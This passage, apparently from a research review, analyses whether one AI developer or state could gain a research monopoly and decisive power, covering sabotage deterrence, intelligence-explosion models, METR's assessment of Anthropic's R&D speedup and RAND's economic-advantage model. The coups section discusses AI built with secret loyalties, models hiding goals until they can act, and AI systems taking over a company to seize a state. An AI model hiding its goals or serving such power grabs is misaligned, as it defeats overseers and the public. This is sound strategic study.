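| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are the team's judgements and depend heavily on its view of how dangerous superintelligence is. A halt would give nobody a research monopoly unless governments exempted a single project, as in Forethought's plan. The team noted that the national project has to keep a substantial lead, avoid sabotage, prevent theft, control its own AI and then use its technology to establish stable international control. If the five steps were independent and each had an 80% chance of success, the plan would have a 33% chance.

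### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states might try to stop such a project before it succeeded. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any state close to dominating AI would threaten the survival of the others, whether it controlled its AI or lost control of it. The others would therefore threaten to sabotage its project, starting with covert interference in training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected this threat to deter any state from openly seeking a monopoly. They called the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers don't attack one another because they expect devastating retaliation.

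A state with most of the world's compute might still not get a research monopoly. It may also need to protect its data centres, power supplies and chip factories from a rival that thought its survival was at stake. A company couldn't do this without a government's help.

The threat works only if, as MIRI's team pointed out, a state can detect a dangerous project and disable it before the project gains a decisive advantage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledged. Satellite images can show a new data centre, but they can't show a new algorithm or whether the chips inside are serving customers or running research. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* identifies this difficulty as a major difference from nuclear weapons.

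Sabotage might not delay a project for long, either. If an attack destroyed half the chips of a project that was quadrupling its compute every year, the project would recover its old size in six months, provided it could still buy chips at that rate. It would also keep its algorithms and staff. To cause a longer delay, an attacker would have to strike repeatedly or destroy something that takes longer to replace, such as an advanced chip factory, which takes four or five years to build. If half the world's compute is spread over around 90 very large sites by 2028, an attacker will also have many more targets.

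Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and two other critics of mutual sabotage doubted that powerful states would have the foresight to take aggressive measures against a rival. Defenders replied in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on foreign AI projects and prepare cyberattacks on data centres as part of their job. This answers the doubt about foresight well, but being ready to attack doesn't mean that a president will order an attack that could start a war.

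States would also have to agree on what the danger is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence depends on each side believing that it risks sabotage or military escalation if it pushes ahead. Better chips and algorithms would make dangerous projects easier to build over time, so the arrangement would probably be temporary. But racing also risks escalation, and deterrence might at least give safety research more time.

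Others want to rely less on threats. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), political scientists at RAND, criticised threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Defenders of MAIM replied that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because an attempt to dominate through superintelligence could itself be an act of war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggested combining mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommended that the United States prepare to withstand the effects of advanced AI, including an adversary's new military capabilities, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The better other countries could withstand these effects, the less a research monopoly would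 be worth to the state that held it, and the less reason they would have to attack that state.

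## How concentration changes the speed and shape of takeoff

A share of the world's compute becomes more valuable once AI does the research, because each improvement then helps produce the next. Whether one developer can leave the others behind depends on how strong this feedback is and how quickly that developer's discoveries spread.

### The software feedback loop

In a software feedback loop, AI improves AI algorithms without any new chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. The loop can run quickly because a new model can start doing research almost as soon as its training ends, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first.

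The central parameter is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so the next doubling takes more work than the last. If *r* is 1.4, it takes $2^{1/1.4}$, or 1.64, times as much work. With twice as many researchers, that takes 82% as long. If *r* is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and therefore 35% longer. In general,

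$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

Software efficiency for training currently doubles about every 4.5 months. Starting from there, the first five doublings would take:

| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 6.1 | 8.2 | 11.0 | 14.8 | 44 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 22 months |
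| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 16 months |

Progress keeps speeding up when *r* is above 1, and continues but keeps slowing down when *r* is below 1, unless the developer adds chips. Taken literally, the last row leads to infinite efficiency after 25 months, which is impossible. Computational and physical limits must eventually push *r* below 1, and nobody knows how much better software can get before then.

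### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. So the best guess is that progress would speed up, but two of the three intervals include values at which it would fade.

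Chan and colleagues used these estimates to work out how fast progress might become after full automation. They let software quality *A* grow according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ is, as before, the exponent on research effort. Averaged over the three fields, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. At that point, AI would make a year's progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

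But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, whereas large research efforts usually waste some work. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months. If λ is 0.5, it takes about 44 months and requires software to become some 15 million times as efficient, so the limits might well come first. A forecast of takeoff speed therefore needs good estimates of both λ and *r*. One reader of another forecast, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, complained that it didn't justify its estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labour, and that half the inputs to a different estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees.

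The data behind *r* are weak too. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas helped. They also measured the fall in the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the compute needed to run a model, and the returns to research on reducing that may be different.

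The most serious problem is that compute grew very fast over the same period. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, only help much at large scale. An estimate of *r* that counts these gains as the result of researchers' work will be too high for a world in which the number of chips stays fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make the true *r* higher than estimated.

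A high *r* may not be enough if AI can't do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives two conditions for sustained acceleration:

$$\lambda\eta > \beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

Here η is how strongly better technology increases effective compute, μ is how quickly it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do, and σ is how easily other work can substitute for those tasks. Suppose λ and η are 1 and β is 0.7, so the first condition holds. If σ is 0.5 and μ is 0.3, the second fails because 0.3 is less than 0.35, and the remaining human work eventually stops progress from accelerating. Cheaper AI researchers would not fix this, because the AI also has to learn new kinds of work fast enough.

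Experiments could hold research back in the same way if they need ever more compute as frontier models grow. Training time could also hold it back, because a large training run can take three months or more, and on the path Chan and colleagues calculated, software efficiency would be doubling in less time than that by the third doubling. Developers might get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model, but no one knows how much a model can be improved this way. Chan and colleagues concluded that automation had not yet raised productivity enough to start a self-sustaining acceleration, though newer systems were probably getting close.

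### When compute supplies the researchers

With full automation, a developer with plenty of chips would not need to hire researchers. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI has enough chips for inference to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

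Automation's effect on the share of chips a developer needs depends on its starting share of researchers. Suppose a developer employs 20% of the world's frontier researchers, and its rivals pool all their chips and researchers. If compute and labour count equally and can partly substitute for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 1), the developer needs 80% of the research chips to match the pool. Once AI does all the researchers' work, it needs only 50%. If its software also lets it run twice as many AI researchers on each chip, it needs about 41%. A developer with 80% of the researchers could match the pool with 20% of the chips before automation but would need 50% afterwards. Automation therefore favours developers that are rich in chips over those that rely on their staff.

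Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an early example of getting research done by spending money on compute. Two human researchers spent about a week on an AI safety problem, training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

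Most research still involves people. According to Chan and colleagues, the proportion of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The work that still depends on people limits how much extra chips can help. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% no faster than before, research could become at most ten times as fast. Anthropic has already run into a version of this limit, known as Amdahl's law, because Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck. A developer's share of compute will roughly match its share of research only when very little of this human work is left. Anthropic expects the pace of research to depend from then on on how much compute is available and how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

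### A three-month lead

Suppose two projects have fully automated their research and have the same chips, but one started three months earlier. Both follow the path that Chan and colleagues calculated, in which each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the last, and neither learns from the other. The table shows each project's software efficiency relative to its starting point.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Ratio |
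| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 54 | 13 | 4.2 |
| 17 | 320 | 31 | 10 |

The follower is always three months behind, but the gap in efficiency grows from 1.6-fold to about tenfold. If *r* were exactly 1, the ratio would stay at 1.6. The widening gap is temporary, because the leader must eventually get close to the limits of software improvement, and the follower will get there three months later. The importance of the lead therefore depends on whether the leader can do something lasting with it before the follower catches up.

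Spillovers shrink the gap, but they have to arrive with less and less delay to keep it the same size. In month 3, a follower that learns each of the leader's discoveries five months late is only a factor of two behind. By month 17, it has to learn them within about 19 days to stay that close. Hiring someone from the leader or working out a method from a released product usually takes longer than that. Renting the leader's newest model could be quick enough, if the leader still rents it out. With a one-month delay, the gap in month 17 would be less than threefold, compared with tenfold when the projects share nothing.

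Unequal compute makes a larger difference than an early start. Suppose a leader has 29% of the world's research compute and five rivals have about 14% each, so the leader has twice as much as any rival. All six start at the same time and work in secret. If research speed is proportional to compute, each rival follows the leader's path at half the speed. In month 17, each rival has reached the point the leader reached after eight and a half months, and the leader's software is about 70 times as efficient as a rival's. If duplicated work means that doubling research compute makes research only 1.4 times as fast, the leader's software is still about 25 times as efficient.

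So the required share could be well below half during a takeoff with a high *r* and no spillovers. But this result depends on every rival working alone. If the five pooled their chips and discoveries, they would have 71% of the compute, and the leader would fall behind. The result also depends on *r* staying high for long enough. With an *r* below 1, the leader would still be ahead, but all six projects would be slowing down and the rivals would have much more time to copy it.

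### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence about a real developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including headcounts, training compute and test scores for unreleased models. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

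METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimated acceleration depends on the method of analysis. METR's alternative methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the scores might understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later improvement look too large. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani reported that progress on messier tasks, which are hard to grade automatically, may not have sped up as much.

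Faster growth in training compute had been ruled out as the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI helped mostly as an assistant to people. METR found that AI working on its own couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Individual employees reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. If both this figure and METR's estimate are right, individual output rose twelvefold while the pace of the company's progress doubled. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and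 some of their extra work may be of little value. Experiments and human decisions may also be slowing the company's progress.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

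An earlier case shows why the missing evidence matters. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was technically true, but "about two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

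METR's result isn't direct evidence that *r* is above 1, because *r* describes what happens when the chips stay fixed and AI does the work. During the study, Anthropic's compute was still growing and people were still directing the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

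The study also doesn't show how far Anthropic has pulled ahead, because METR examined only one company. Suppose Anthropic and a rival started level, and Anthropic then worked at twice the old pace for a year. A rival still at the old pace would need another 12 months to reach the point Anthropic had reached by the end of that year. A rival working at 1.5 times the old pace would need only four more months, and one that had also doubled its pace would be level. Other leading developers also use AI throughout their research, so they have probably sped up too.

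Secrecy may nevertheless be giving Anthropic an advantage that public tests don't show. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter, thezvi, that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump with no lasting acceleration. Including the latest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Rivals can't rent those models or train on their outputs, so they lack one of the main ways to keep up. To turn faster research into a research monopoly, a developer would have to withhold both its best models and its account of what made the research faster, and Anthropic is already withholding both.

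### Running out of other people's chips

A developer can also speed up its progress by taking a larger share of the world's compute, but only until there is little left to take. After that, as Epoch AI pointed out, its compute can grow only about as fast as chip production.

Davidson (2023) built this effect into a forecast, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, before the current boom in data centres. He guessed that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do a fifth of them. In a simple version of the model that ignores help from AI, the effective compute in the largest training run grows fivefold a year at first. Growth falls to about 2.5-fold a year once that run can no longer take a larger fraction of the world's chips.

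If the world's AI chips are already concentrated, the compute used in the largest training run has less room to jump suddenly. If that run uses 1% of the chips, moving the rest to it would increase its compute a hundredfold, which is halfway across Davidson's gap on a logarithmic scale. If it already uses half of them, its compute can at most double. Davidson found that the model's fastest takeoffs, lasting less than a year, came mostly from cases with a small gap and plenty of spare chips.

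The immediate slowdown may be modest, because software is improving as well. If a leader's chips grow threefold a year instead of fourfold, its effective compute grows 18-fold instead of 24-fold, and it takes about 10% longer to reach any given level. The slowdown is larger if spending on chips stops rising. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so if the world's stock tripled one year, the same spending the next year would increase it about 1.9-fold. Effective compute would then grow 11-fold, and reaching any given level would take about 30% longer than with 24-fold growth.

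With chips improving at that rate, keeping up fourfold growth would require world spending to triple every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thought growth on that scale would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

How much this matters depends on *r*. If *r* is above 1 and AI does the research, software progress can keep accelerating even if the number of chips grows slowly. If *r* is below 1, faster software progress depends on adding chips, so a slowdown in chip production slows software progress too.

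Small rivals would still have room to grow when the leader does not. Suppose a leader has 80% of the world's compute, that total grows 2.6-fold a year, and a rival with 5% quadruples its compute each year. The rival doubles its share in about 19 months, while the leader's growth is slowing.

### Who can slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. At the end of 2025, Anthropic and the three companies that supported the call used about 84% of the compute of the five largest frontier developers, and Meta used the rest.

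Anthropic said in June that one company could pause immediately, but that it wanted others to join in because a pause by one company mainly changes who is in front. The longer a company's lead, the longer it can slow down without losing first place. With a six-month lead, it could stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before a rival that kept going caught up. But if the best models of three companies are only weeks apart, whichever one slows down alone soon falls to third place.

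A dominant developer could slow down without asking anyone, and might even earn more by doing so. When AI does the research, a developer can slow it by moving chips from research to serving customers. If research speed is proportional to compute, moving half of the research chips would halve the pace, and those chips would bring in revenue. A company with a two-year lead could keep that revenue for longer than one with close rivals, whose customers will leave when its models fall behind.

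But no competitor could make a dominant developer slow down. If it decided to go faster, it could use more of its chips for research, and outsiders would know only what it chose to disclose. With several close rivals, the public at least sees new models regularly and can compare them. Progress may also be slower when rivals split the chips and repeat one another's work in secret, although competition pushes each to do more research than it otherwise would.

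Rivals can slow down together only if each can check that the others have done so. Anthropic thought a joint slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that cheated could take the lead. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers did so verifiably.

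METR's study shows how hard this checking would be. Chan and Huamani reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that explaining the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. But a rival would want this kind of evidence before trusting a slowdown. Independent evaluators could avoid this problem by examining the evidence and telling the other companies only whether the developer was complying. Anthropic has committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, but they could verify a joint slowdown only if its rivals did the same and governments or companies trusted the results.

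A badly designed slowdown could also create the monopoly it was supposed to make safer. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use such powers to hold back every company except a favoured one. In the earlier example, the leading developer has 30% of the world's research compute and its seven rivals have 10% each. If the government made the rivals cut their research by 90% and exempted the leader, the leader's share of the remaining research would rise to 81% without it buying any more chips.

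## Whether a research monopoly would give decisive power

A company with a research monopoly would have the world's best AI, but it would have no army, no territory and no power to tax. To dominate others, it would have to turn its lead into military strength, political control or enormous wealth. How long a lead it would need depends partly on how fast technology is advancing.

### The shrinking lead

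Kokotajlo argued from the history of war that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He thought the whole of 1939 Germany, moved to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of beating every other country combined. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. Aircraft fighting others built 30 years earlier could keep winning until they ran out of ammunition. Small, advanced countries also defeated much larger empires during the colonial era.

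For much of earlier history, a 30-year lead probably wasn't enough. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo therefore conjectured that the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up:

$$\text{lead needed} = \frac{30\text{ years}}{\text{speed relative to the Industrial Revolution}}$$

If AI makes progress 10 times as fast, the lead needed falls to 3 years, and at 100 times as fast it falls to about four months.

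In 2026, the best American models are about seven months ahead of China's. For a seven-month lead to be worth 30 years of Industrial Revolution progress, technology would have to advance about 50 times as fast as it did then. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that estimate doesn't cover weapons or factories.

Kokotajlo's scenario requires faster progress than he assumed. He imagined that the leading AI companies stop publishing, that one of them is a year ahead, and that leaks cut its lead to six months partway through the takeoff. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution. But if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so the leader might fall well short of a 30-year lead. His figures would be right if progress were 30 to 300 times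 as fast by that point in the takeoff.

The historical comparison also has weaknesses. The trade and transport networks of 1910 couldn't have supplied a German army from 1939, so the army might have stopped functioning soon after it arrived. None of the examples involves a defender with nuclear weapons. Such a defender could destroy an attacker's cities even if the rest of its equipment was 30 years out of date.

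A bigger problem is that the conjecture assumes AI would speed everything up equally. In 30 years, a country could invent better weapons and build them in large numbers. A country with a four-month lead in AI might have a better drone design for four months, but the outcome of a war would depend on how many drones it could make in that time. Unless AI speeds up factories as much as research, the lead needed for decisive power will shrink less than the formula implies.

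Kokotajlo called his model "a bit janky" and said he had guessed how far the required lead would shrink. He thought that if the lead needed for dominance had historically shrunk as the number of new ideas per year rose, that would be good evidence for a better version of the model.

He also acknowledged that nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. He thought any great power of 1910 could have taken over most of Africa, Asia and South America if the others hadn't resisted. Several countries were always near the frontier and kept one another in check. A research monopoly matters for this argument because it would leave no other developer near the frontier.

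### Companies and states

Christiano accepted much of this argument for major powers. He thought one of them could plausibly pull ahead in technology and then easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. But he doubted that a company could do the same.

His reason was mainly economic. A company that keeps its technology to itself gives up sales, and in a fast-growing economy it soon becomes poor compared with companies that sell. If its competitors' income doubles every year while it lives on a fixed annual sum from investors, then after three years its budget relative to theirs is an eighth of what it was. A state could avoid this by taxing the whole economy, because its revenue would grow as fast as everyone else's income.

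The history of war is also a worse guide to companies than to countries. Germany in 1939 had an army, factories and millions of workers. The equivalent for a company would be a single firm sent back 30 years. It would have remarkable products, but it would probably need a government to help turn them into weapons and to protect it while it did so.

Events in 2026 support Christiano's distinction. The American government reportedly restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models for 18 days, and Anthropic had no comparable power over the government.

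Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight a state if it could take control of one. He pointed out that small groups often gain control of much larger ones. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he imagined a corporation using technology to help it take over the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". He usually imagined that the company's own AI systems had already taken it over.

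If he is right, a company needs far less power than Christiano assumed, because it only has to influence the people who control the army and the tax system. But the captured state would still have to dominate other countries. If the company had, say, a 20% chance of capturing its government, and the government then had a 30% chance of dominating the world, the plan would have a 6% chance of success.

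### How a few people might capture a state

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how advanced AI could make it easier to stage a coup. Even dictators depend on many other people. Soldiers can refuse orders, officials can resign and workers can strike. If AI could do their jobs, a leader would no longer need their support.

AI workers might be loyal to one person. For example, a head of state might insist that military AI obey his orders, and its designers might not settle what it should do when those orders are illegal. The head of a leading developer could also use obedient AI to build secret loyalties into later models, and governments might then use those models without knowing about the loyalties. Finally, a few people might have sole access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. Sole access would also make the other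 two dangers worse, because their AI could help them hide its loyalties from everyone else.

A research monopoly would make sole access much more likely. Forethought judged that the risk of a coup would be significantly higher with only one frontier project, though still serious with several. A monopoly would also weaken many of the safeguards Forethought recommended. Governments could not buy military AI from several independent companies if only one made the best systems. Auditors looking for hidden loyalties would have less capable tools than the company they were auditing.

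A company would face a conflict between secrecy and influence. An AI's singular or secret loyalties only matter if governments and armies use it, so the company would have to sell the AI or give it away, and rivals could then learn from its outputs. A company that kept its best models in-house would protect its research lead but would have to rely on what a few people outside the government could do with those models.

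The mechanism depends on AI far more capable than anything available when Forethought wrote. Its calculation that a company could run millions or billions of AI workers by 2030 assumes that AI would by then be as efficient as the human brain. Researchers have shown that a model can hide its goals until it gets a chance to act on them, which supports the concern about secret loyalties. There is much less evidence that anyone could gain sole access to such AI. When President Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, other American companies had models of similar ability.

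### RAND's model of economic advantage

A leader might also dominate by becoming much richer than everyone else. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models when a lead in AI would reinforce itself through ordinary economic activity. A leader has a decisive economic advantage (DEA) when this feedback keeps widening the lead and the follower can no longer restore the balance.

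The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The first is in the quality of their technology (Δ*x*), the second is in how widely they use AI (Δ*z*), and the third is in their computing hardware (Δ*h*). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means that the two are level, and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The leader begins with a temporary head start. Once this has ended, and if both have enough hardware, the first two gaps change like this:

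$$\Delta\dot{x} = \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta z \qquad\qquad \Delta\dot{z} = \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z$$

The λ terms are usually negative, because followers copy technology and learn to use it. At −0.14, a gap left to itself would halve in about five years. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, for example by producing data. ρ measures how much better technology encourages wider use. If both λ terms are negative, the gaps grow only if

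$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

Suppose both gaps close at 0.14 a year, so the right-hand side is 0.0196. If β and ρ are both 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and the leader pulls away. If both are 0.13, their product is 0.0169 and the follower catches up.

These two cases would take a long time to tell apart. If the leader starts with a twofold lead in both technology and AI use, after 20 years its lead in each is 2.3-fold in the first case and 1.8-fold in the second. Crossing the threshold changes whether the gap grows or shrinks, but doesn't by itself make the leader dominant.

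Sytsma found a second condition for the case in which hardware limits how much AI the economies can use. The leader spends some of its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, improves its technology and earns still more. The gap in hardware follows

$$\Delta\dot{h} = \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\,\Delta h$$

where Δ*y* is the gap in income and μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. When capital moves quickly to wherever it is most productive, the gaps can grow if

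$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

If the technology gap closes at 0.14 a year, the hardware gap closes at 0.20, and μ is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.021. With β at 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.025 and the leader pulls away. With β at 0.4, it is 0.020 and the follower catches up. A shortage of chips can therefore protect a leader able to outspend its rival.

The leader also pulls away if λ*x* is positive. This would happen if the leader's AI improved the next generation of AI faster than the follower could copy it.

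In this model, a complete and lasting research monopoly is enough for a DEA, but the advantage could take decades to become very large. If the follower can't copy the leader's technology at all, λ*x* is zero, and so is the right-hand side of both conditions. Any positive feedback is then enough for the gap to grow. With β and ρ at 0.13, which was too low when the follower could copy, a twofold lead would eventually take about nine years to become fourfold.

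### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values. β and ρ each ranged from 0 to 1. The values for how fast the follower catches up in using AI were based mainly on the spread of smartphones. The values for μ corresponded to spending between 0.3% and 10% of national income a year on AI hardware. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly.

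| Head start | Runs in which the leader pulls away, fast / slow capital | Leader is 100 times richer within 20 years, fast capital | Same, slow capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 80% / 76% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 80% / 78% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 79% / 80% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 78% / 80% | 62% | 58% |

The leader pulled away in almost four fifths of the runs, and its income reached 100 times the follower's in about half. If a leader that rich spent 10% of its income on hardware, its hardware budget would be ten times the follower's entire income. In the other runs where the leader pulled away, its income after 20 years averaged only 30% more than the follower's.

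In the model, a longer head start made extreme gaps more likely but hardly changed how often the leader pulled away, which depended on the strength of the feedback.

These percentages depend heavily on the range that Sytsma chose for λ*x*, so they are not probabilities for the real world. The range was −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so λ*x* was positive in about 62% of runs, and the leader always pulls away in those runs. The upper limit came from a forecast of how much automated research would speed up software, and from the assumptions that half of the progress matters to the wider economy and a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. A smaller upper limit would have produced many fewer runs with extreme gaps.

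The runs with a negative λ*x* are more informative. There were probably about 1,500 of them, and the leader pulled away in roughly 650. It became 100 times richer in only 82, or about 5% of the 1,500, almost always by reinvesting its income in hardware. The feedback between technology and use was enough on its own in only two of those 82, because the leader usually ran short of hardware first.

Extreme gaps also took years to develop. In a shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma put the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years when the technology improved itself and 14.5 years when it didn't. The fastest cases took about three years.

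Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader was five times richer. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it limits the spread of the leader's AI, for example by keeping it out of other countries' markets.

| Follower's policy | 100-fold gaps prevented when λ*x* is positive | When λ*x* is negative |
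| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works poorly in the first column because even the strong version lowers λ*x* by only 0.06. If λ*x* starts at 0.30, the technology gap is still self-reinforcing. Strong denial prevented about a quarter of these cases when it began early enough. Sytsma concluded that a weak policy adopted early generally works better than a strong one adopted late. The high success rates in the second column come from only about 80 runs.

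The follower may not be able to carry out these policies, though. The model assumes that an economy with a fifth of the leader's income can restrict the leader's chips and research. In 2026 the United States leads in AI and also controls chip exports, so China could not easily impose such restrictions on it.

The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, that nobody loses control of it, that there are no allies or other countries, and that the strength of each feedback never changes. If followers caught up faster when they were further behind, some of the gaps that grow forever in the model would instead level off, though at a large size. Sytsma stressed that a DEA wouldn't let a leader force others to obey. It describes wealth, and turning that wealth into power would depend on armies, institutions and political choices.

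Developments in 2026 support the hardware loop better than the rest of the model. AI companies are using their revenue to buy more compute, and the world is spending almost 1% of its output on AI infrastructure, well within Sytsma's range. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but part of that difference comes from export controls rather than reinvested income.

There is no clear sign yet that the technology gap is self-reinforcing. The best open-weight models have stayed about three or four months behind the frontier since 2023. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, a follower that stays four months behind faces a constant gap on the model's logarithmic scale. Wider use of AI might even help China, the follower, if it collects data from its factories that American developers can't get.

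### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson, who built the compute-centric model of takeoff, considered a more extreme version of the economic route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asked whether one country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone.

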